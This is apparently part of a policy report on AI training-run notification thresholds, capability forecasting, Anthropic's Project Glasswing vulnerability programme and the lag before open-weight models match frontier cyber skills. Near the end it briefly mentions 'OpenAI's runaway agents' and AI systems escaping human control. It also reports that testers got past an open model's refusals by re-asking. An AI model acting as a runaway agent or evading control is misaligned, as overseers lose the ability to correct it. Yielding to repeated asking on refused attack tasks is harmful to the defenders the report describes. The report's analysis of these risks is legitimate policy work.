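CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters the bill represents the framework's proposals. But public accounts do not confirm that the draft kept the framework's financial conditions. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), for example, attributes them to the framework and not to the bill. Sacks's warning about independent developers is stronger if the draft dropped these conditions and wrong for now if it kept them, though growing companies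 could still cross the fixed dollar thresholds later.

Anthropic does not seem to have answered him directly. In October, Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, responded to what he considered the four main criticisms of the draft. His reply covers state laws, the power to block models, the level of harm needed to block one, and the lessons of the summer's incidents, but not the compute threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

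Sacks is right that a threshold of 10^25 operations no longer identifies frontier models on its own. At the price Heim and Koessler used, $1.80 an hour for an H100 chip, a run of that size costs about $7 million on their optimistic assumptions and about $12.5 million at the speed Meta reported for Llama 3. Many start-ups could afford either. Epoch AI's list already included runs by Mistral and Inflection that were close to the threshold.

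However, Sacks compares the threshold with the largest models, and a safety rule should also consider what a model trained at the threshold can do. If efficiency has tripled each year since GPT-4's release, a 10^25 run in late 2026 would match a run of about 6×10^26 in early 2023, or 28 times GPT-4's training compute. Anthropic expects the compute needed for dangerous models to keep falling, which would make a fixed threshold too high over time, rather than too low as Sacks's reasoning implies. Its framework therefore calls for a yearly review and an eventual move to thresholds based on ability.

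The draft bill would require tests, public safety plans, incident reports and regular visits from outside evaluators for developers above the threshold, which could be expensive for a small company. The reports that BIS proposed in 2024 would have taken far less work. Sacks's objection therefore applies strongly to the full set of duties but only weakly to a short notice, and lawmakers could set a lower threshold for the notice than for the other duties.

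### Predicting a particular ability

Officials would learn more from a notice if developers could also forecast what the model will be able to do. Developers have had some success at this. According to its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI predicted the model's results on a set of programming problems before training had finished, by extrapolating from smaller models that had used at most a thousandth of the compute. The forecast was close on most of the problems OpenAI tried to predict.

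The task suited forecasting because the smaller models could already solve some of the problems, which gave OpenAI a trend to extend, and because OpenAI left out the hardest problems. Ordinary programming is also not dangerous in itself, although it is related to hacking.

Forecasts of hacking ability, the ability that worried governments most, have been less accurate. UK AISI underestimated how fast AI cyber skills were growing in November 2025 and again in February 2026. It extrapolated from past results over time rather than from the size of a particular training run, so its forecasts don't directly test what a developer could have predicted.

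Part of the difficulty comes from how testers measure success. Heim and Koessler note that some apparent jumps come from all-or-nothing tests, in which a model gets no credit for nearly succeeding. In UK AISI's simulated attack, a model has to complete 32 steps. If every step had the same independent chance of success, the chance of completing the attack would be that probability raised to the power of 32.

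| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Real steps differ in difficulty and are not independent, but the effect is similar. Mythos Preview averaged only six more steps than Claude Opus 4.6, yet it finished the attack three times in ten and the older model never did. The average number of steps rose fairly smoothly, so a forecaster could have followed that trend, but the number of completed attacks stayed at zero until April 2026.

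Even with partial scores, a trend from small models can point in the wrong direction, because on some tasks models get worse as they grow and then improve again at larger sizes. A developer also has to know which abilities to measure. If it never tests its small models on a certain kind of biological work, it cannot forecast how a large one will do at it.

Forecasts should improve once training is under way, because the developer can test partly trained copies of the model. The early signs that Anthropic noticed while training Mythos Preview were a useful but broad warning, and they appeared after the deadline for any notice due at the start of training.

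### Rising thresholds, spending and forecasts

Lawmakers could move the threshold as technology changes, but they would first have to decide what they want to keep constant. To cover models of the same ability, the threshold has to fall as methods improve. To cover roughly the same small group of developers, it has to rise with the largest runs, which *Training Compute Thresholds* found were growing about fourfold a year. Starting from 10^25 operations, three years of change would give:

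| Aim | Yearly change | Threshold after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Cover models of the same ability | Divide by 3 | 3.7×10^23 |
| Cover models equally close to the frontier | Multiply by 4 | 6.4×10^26 |

The two thresholds differ by a factor of more than 1,700. The lower one would cover the largest K2-Horizon model and probably many university projects, while the higher one would cover none of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list that have a numerical estimate. Both aims are reasonable, but no single threshold can serve both for long.

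The law could make the threshold rise automatically by setting it at, say, one-tenth of the largest run so far, but this would have worked erratically. Before xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, the largest run with an estimate on Epoch AI's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, at 5.0×10^25, which would have put the threshold at 5×10^24. Grok 3 would have raised it about ninefold, to 4.6×10^25. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a week later with an estimated 3.4×10^25, would have been exempt. Developers also rarely publish the size of their runs, so a company could not tell whether it had to report unless the government announced the current threshold.

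Thresholds based on spending or revenue deal with Sacks's complaint more directly. Companies already keep accounts, and an independent developer can easily tell that it does not earn $500 million a year. But these thresholds measure the company's finances rather than the model. Under the financial conditions in Anthropic's framework, a start-up with little revenue could spend about $700 million, at Heim and Koessler's price, on a run of 10^27 operations and remain exempt if it kept its yearly research spending below $1 billion. The rule would then not cover a model as large as the ones Sacks calls the frontier.

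Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring notice of every very large run and applying the financial conditions only to the more expensive duties. A one-page notice would add little to the cost of a training run of 10^27 operations.

Thresholds based on ability would suit decisions about safeguards and release much better than compute thresholds, because they concern what a model can do. But they cannot replace compute for early notice, because nobody can test a model before it exists. Heim and Koessler exclude ability tests and user numbers as first filters for this reason, although both could help to identify a dangerous or widely used model later.

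Adding a forecast to the notice would keep the early date while giving officials something closer to what they need. Developers already make some of these predictions for their own purposes, as the K2-Horizon team did when it chose its training data. A useful notice could include:

- the type of model, such as text or video, and the planned compute for each stage of training;
- a range of expected scores on a few agreed tests, including partial scores for cyber and biological tasks;
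- the results from smaller models on which the forecast rests;
- the points during training at which the developer will test the model and update the forecast.

A developer might predict low scores to avoid attention, and at first officials would have little way to catch it. After comparing predictions with results for a few finished models, they would know which developers' predictions to trust. An honest prediction could still miss an ability that appears late in training, so the updates during training matter more than the original prediction. If a partly trained model scored above its predicted range on a hacking test, officials would have a specific reason to call the developer while weeks of training remained.

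## What governments could do with the extra time

How much the extra months help depends on how much officials know about the model. If they know only that a very large model is coming, they can reserve testers, get security clearances for staff, inspect the developer's security and rehearse a response. But they cannot fix a particular flaw in a bank's software, because nobody has found it yet.

| Action | What officials need to know | When they could know it |
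|---|---|---|
| Reserve testers and clear staff | Roughly when the developer will finish the model | Before training |
| Inspect the security around the weights | Who will train the model, and where | Before training |
| Rehearse a response, or pay for more people to repair software | The general kind of danger | Before training, from a forecast or from tests of earlier models |
| Warn an industry | What the model could do to that industry's systems | Once a partly trained version exists |
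| Fix a program | The exact flaw | After someone has run the model on that program |
| Restrict access to the model | Evidence of a danger that existing models do not already pose | After tests of the version the public will get |

In biology, officials could ask every company that sells custom-made DNA to screen its customers more carefully. But until someone had tested the model, they could not tell a particular laboratory which of its materials had become more dangerous.

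Even the actions at the top of the table need more information than the EU requires in a notice. With only a compute estimate, officials would have to ask the developer for a date and location before they could book testers or inspect a building.

### Project Glasswing

The best-documented attempt to use the time before a wider release is Project Glasswing, a programme run by the AI company Anthropic. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which had completed UK AISI's simulated corporate attack, to organisations that could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software.

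Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. On 2 June, it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

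The original partners had a head start of at least 63 days before Fable 5's general release, and many had begun several weeks before the announcement. The 150 newcomers had seven days at most, since each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before starting.

The model found flaws quickly. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. By 22 May, according to the first progress update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Mozilla had fixed 271 in one version of the Firefox browser.

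Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects and reports its progress on a public dashboard. The May figures below come from a copy of the dashboard's text posted by Openwall (2026), a software security project, and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
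|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a fix | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| No known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog of unfixed flaws almost tripled in 164 days. Maintainers fixed about 3.2 flaws a day over that period, and at that rate they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. The dashboard also counts a flaw as fixed once maintainers release a fix, which users still have to install.

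These figures somewhat overstate the danger, because many of the flaws are minor, some fixes are not counted, and Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company removed many duplicates before the November update, so the two columns are only roughly comparable.

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, also doubts the numbers. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), he compared Anthropic's records about five months into the project. The dashboard then listed 421 fixed flaws, but the detailed ledger behind it showed 202. Where both Claude and the maintainers had rated a flaw, Claude called 91.5% of them high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Anthropic's own progress update also reports disagreement with the model's ratings. Reviewers, mostly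 from outside security firms, checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical and agreed with the rating for 62.4% of them.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that Anthropic withheld details and that almost nothing had been patched. He also denied that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about that, attackers already had comparable tools, and the partners' head start was smaller than it looked. Anthropic accepts that generally available models can find many flaws, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find.

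Organisations that control their own code patched flaws faster than open-source maintainers. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, these organisations used a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Open-source maintainers had to check reports from strangers and write the fixes, often unpaid, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. By November, six outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 of them had reached maintainers through this route, partly because of a lack of staff.

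The strongest argument that an unspecific notice could have helped is that a government could have hired reviewers and paid maintainers without knowing about any particular flaw, even though nobody could have fixed the OpenBSD flaw before the model found it. On the estimated calendar for Mythos Preview, officials would have received a notice around 21 November 2025 even under the late reading of the EU duty, more than four months before the announcement. They would still have had to guess that the model would be good at hacking. But UK AISI's trend in cyber skills already gave them reason to expect this, and they could have acted on the trend without any notice.

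Fixes also need to reach users quickly, because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, worked from Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. For six releases of the browser, the model turned these fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. A government that spends its extra months only on finding flaws could therefore leave users exposed for longer than one that also helps them install updates.

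### The time before an ability spreads

Governments can still prepare after a closed model is released publicly, because its developer can block harmful requests and cut off customers. This changes when someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model, because users can then remove the safeguards.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between an AI ability first appearing and becoming widely available. She argues that training the best model of the day gets more expensive, while reaching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A government that tried to contain a dangerous ability permanently would therefore have to monitor more and more people with smaller and smaller computers, and its controls would become more invasive and less effective. Toner instead wants governments to delay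 the spread a little and use that time to make society less vulnerable.

For cyberattacks, she suggests training the companies that run critical infrastructure, building defensive tools with the best models, and planning for recovery after a major attack. For biology, her examples include DNA screening, broad-spectrum antivirals, stocks of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. She offers these as illustrations, since she is not an expert in either field. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also recommends reducing the harm that a given AI ability does once it has spread, because controlling development gets harder as the number of developers grows.

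In Toner's account, the buffer begins when people can clearly forecast a dangerous ability, which may be before any model has it. Notice of a training run might therefore start the buffer if it includes a credible forecast of such an ability, but not if it gives only the run's size.

Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
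| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, mid-2026 | Cyber skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, tests in April 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |

The groups used different tests and models, so the differences between their results do not show that the gap is widening. UK AISI used similar tests throughout and found that the gap had narrowed from between six and ten months in 2025. Its four-month estimate came from short tasks and its seven-month estimate from a simulated attack. UK AISI considers the simulation weaker evidence because it relied on fewer exercises.

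Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April, so an open equivalent would arrive between early August and early November 2026 if the lag is four to seven months. But UK AISI warns that its estimate of the lag does not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview made. Anthropic said on 2 June that it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, which would mean December 2026 at the earliest.

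The lag adds the same number of days whichever signal a government relies on. The table adds UK AISI's range to the days of warning before Mythos Preview's release given in the earlier comparison.

| Signal | Days before release | With a lag of 4 months | With a lag of 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notice, early reading | 197–234 | 319–356 | 411–448 |
| EU notice, late reading | 137 | 259 | 351 |
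| Start of government testing | 7–28 | 129–150 | 221–242 |

Even on the late reading, notice arrives 109 to 130 days before testing starts. Notice gives officials five to twenty times as much warning as testing does if they must be ready by release, but at most twice as much if they have until an open model catches up. The case for early notice is therefore weakest for dangers that arise mainly when an ability spreads. Tests shortly before release may leave enough time to prepare for those, provided open models don't start catching up faster and officials start at once.

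Seven months was not enough for Glasswing, since by 2 November, five days before the end of UK AISI's range, maintainers had fixed only about an eighth of the open-source flaws reported to them. An open model would also make attacks cheaper. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the open models did not get as far as Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a shorter task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

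Defenders can use open models too. In July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help resist OpenAI's runaway agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic quoted in the article replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. The article says the White House's voluntary reviews reportedly leave out open models so far, so American officials may have no formal way to tell when the buffer is about to end. They can still test such models informally, as CAISI did with UK AISI in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest frontier models.

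The buffer does not protect against theft of the weights or misuse by employees before release. Toner also says her argument does not cover AI systems that escape human control. For all three risks, the extra months before internal use matter more than the lag after release.

### Have governments acted on an early signal?

Officials have acted quickly on news of a finished model. On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the model and were protecting their systems, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that White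 House adviser Kevin Hassett later confirmed the meeting on television.

Officials met with the banks 42 days after Anthropic's staff began using the model widely. They could have held the meeting earlier if they had known in February what the model could do, but a notice sent at the start of training would have given them little to tell the banks.

The briefing was also private and small. Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* gives the number of banks as five and proposes a formal procedure for such meetings. A government could write one at any time, with rules on whom to invite and when to tell everyone else. Without a procedure, the largest firms hear of a danger first and smaller ones, which may have weaker defences, have to wait.

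No government is publicly known to have taken comparable action based on a training notice. This is weak evidence that none has, because almost nothing about the BIS survey or the EU notices is public. A government that used a notice to move a few testers or inspect a data centre would also have little reason to announce it.

### The costs of early notice

Most large runs will not produce a model that calls for emergency measures, so preparing fully for each would waste money. The forecast cited earlier implies 20 to 78 new models a year above 10^25 operations. If a government reserved six testers for four weeks for each model, it would need about 10 to 41 full-time testers. At $400,000 a person, that is roughly $4 million to $16 million a year, compared with CAISI's whole budget of $10 million.

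An alarm is far more disruptive if officials respond by restricting a model. Anthropic said the June order against Fable 5 withdrew a model that hundreds of millions of people could use, based on evidence the company had heard only verbally. Heim and Koessler propose light duties when the evidence is crude, a safeguard that suits a training notice well. Officials could use the notice to book a test or ask about security, and wait for results before restricting anything.

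If details of a planned run leaked, a competitor could learn a great deal from its date, size and location. Kolt and colleagues therefore propose sending details of training only to governments, and the Defense Production Act would have barred BIS from publishing them in most cases. Governments can also reduce the risk by collecting less information. Officials who only want to reserve testers need just an expected finishing date and a contact, and they can inspect data centre plans on the developer's premises instead of keeping a copy.

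As another precaution, a developer could give a regulator a short readable notice and a hash of its detailed training plan. A hash is a string of characters computed from a text, and nobody can recover the text from it. The regulator could later check what the developer had planned and when, without having held the plan in the meantime. Anthropic uses hashes in a similar way for unpatched flaws. It publishes a hash of the full description before it reveals a flaw, and once it releases the details, anyone can check that they match.

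Advance notices could add to the pressure to race. If a developer learned that a rival had begun a run of 10^27 operations, it might start its own run sooner or cut its testing short. Countries might react in the same way. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it called the model's cyber skills another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". The effect of a notice might be modest, because leading developers already expect their rivals to be training something and see new releases every couple of months. Governments could guard against this pressure by keeping notices confidential, and could still inform the public by publishing yearly totals without naming companies or dates. But confidentiality would not stop a government that reads the notices from urging its own country's developers to move faster.

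Kolt and colleagues doubted in 2024 that governments had the skills to use what developers sent them. Glasswing shows that even fairly accurate reports can arrive faster than people can review them. By November, Claude models had reported 37,966 possible flaws, and the outside firms had reviewed 6,376.

Training notices would be far fewer than reports of software flaws, but each would be harder to judge because a reviewer can't reproduce a forecast as they can a flaw. It would help to use a standard form that includes expected test scores and to send every notice directly to the government's own testers. They could ask the developer for an early version of the model when a forecast looked worrying. An office without testers would do better to hire them before demanding more reports.
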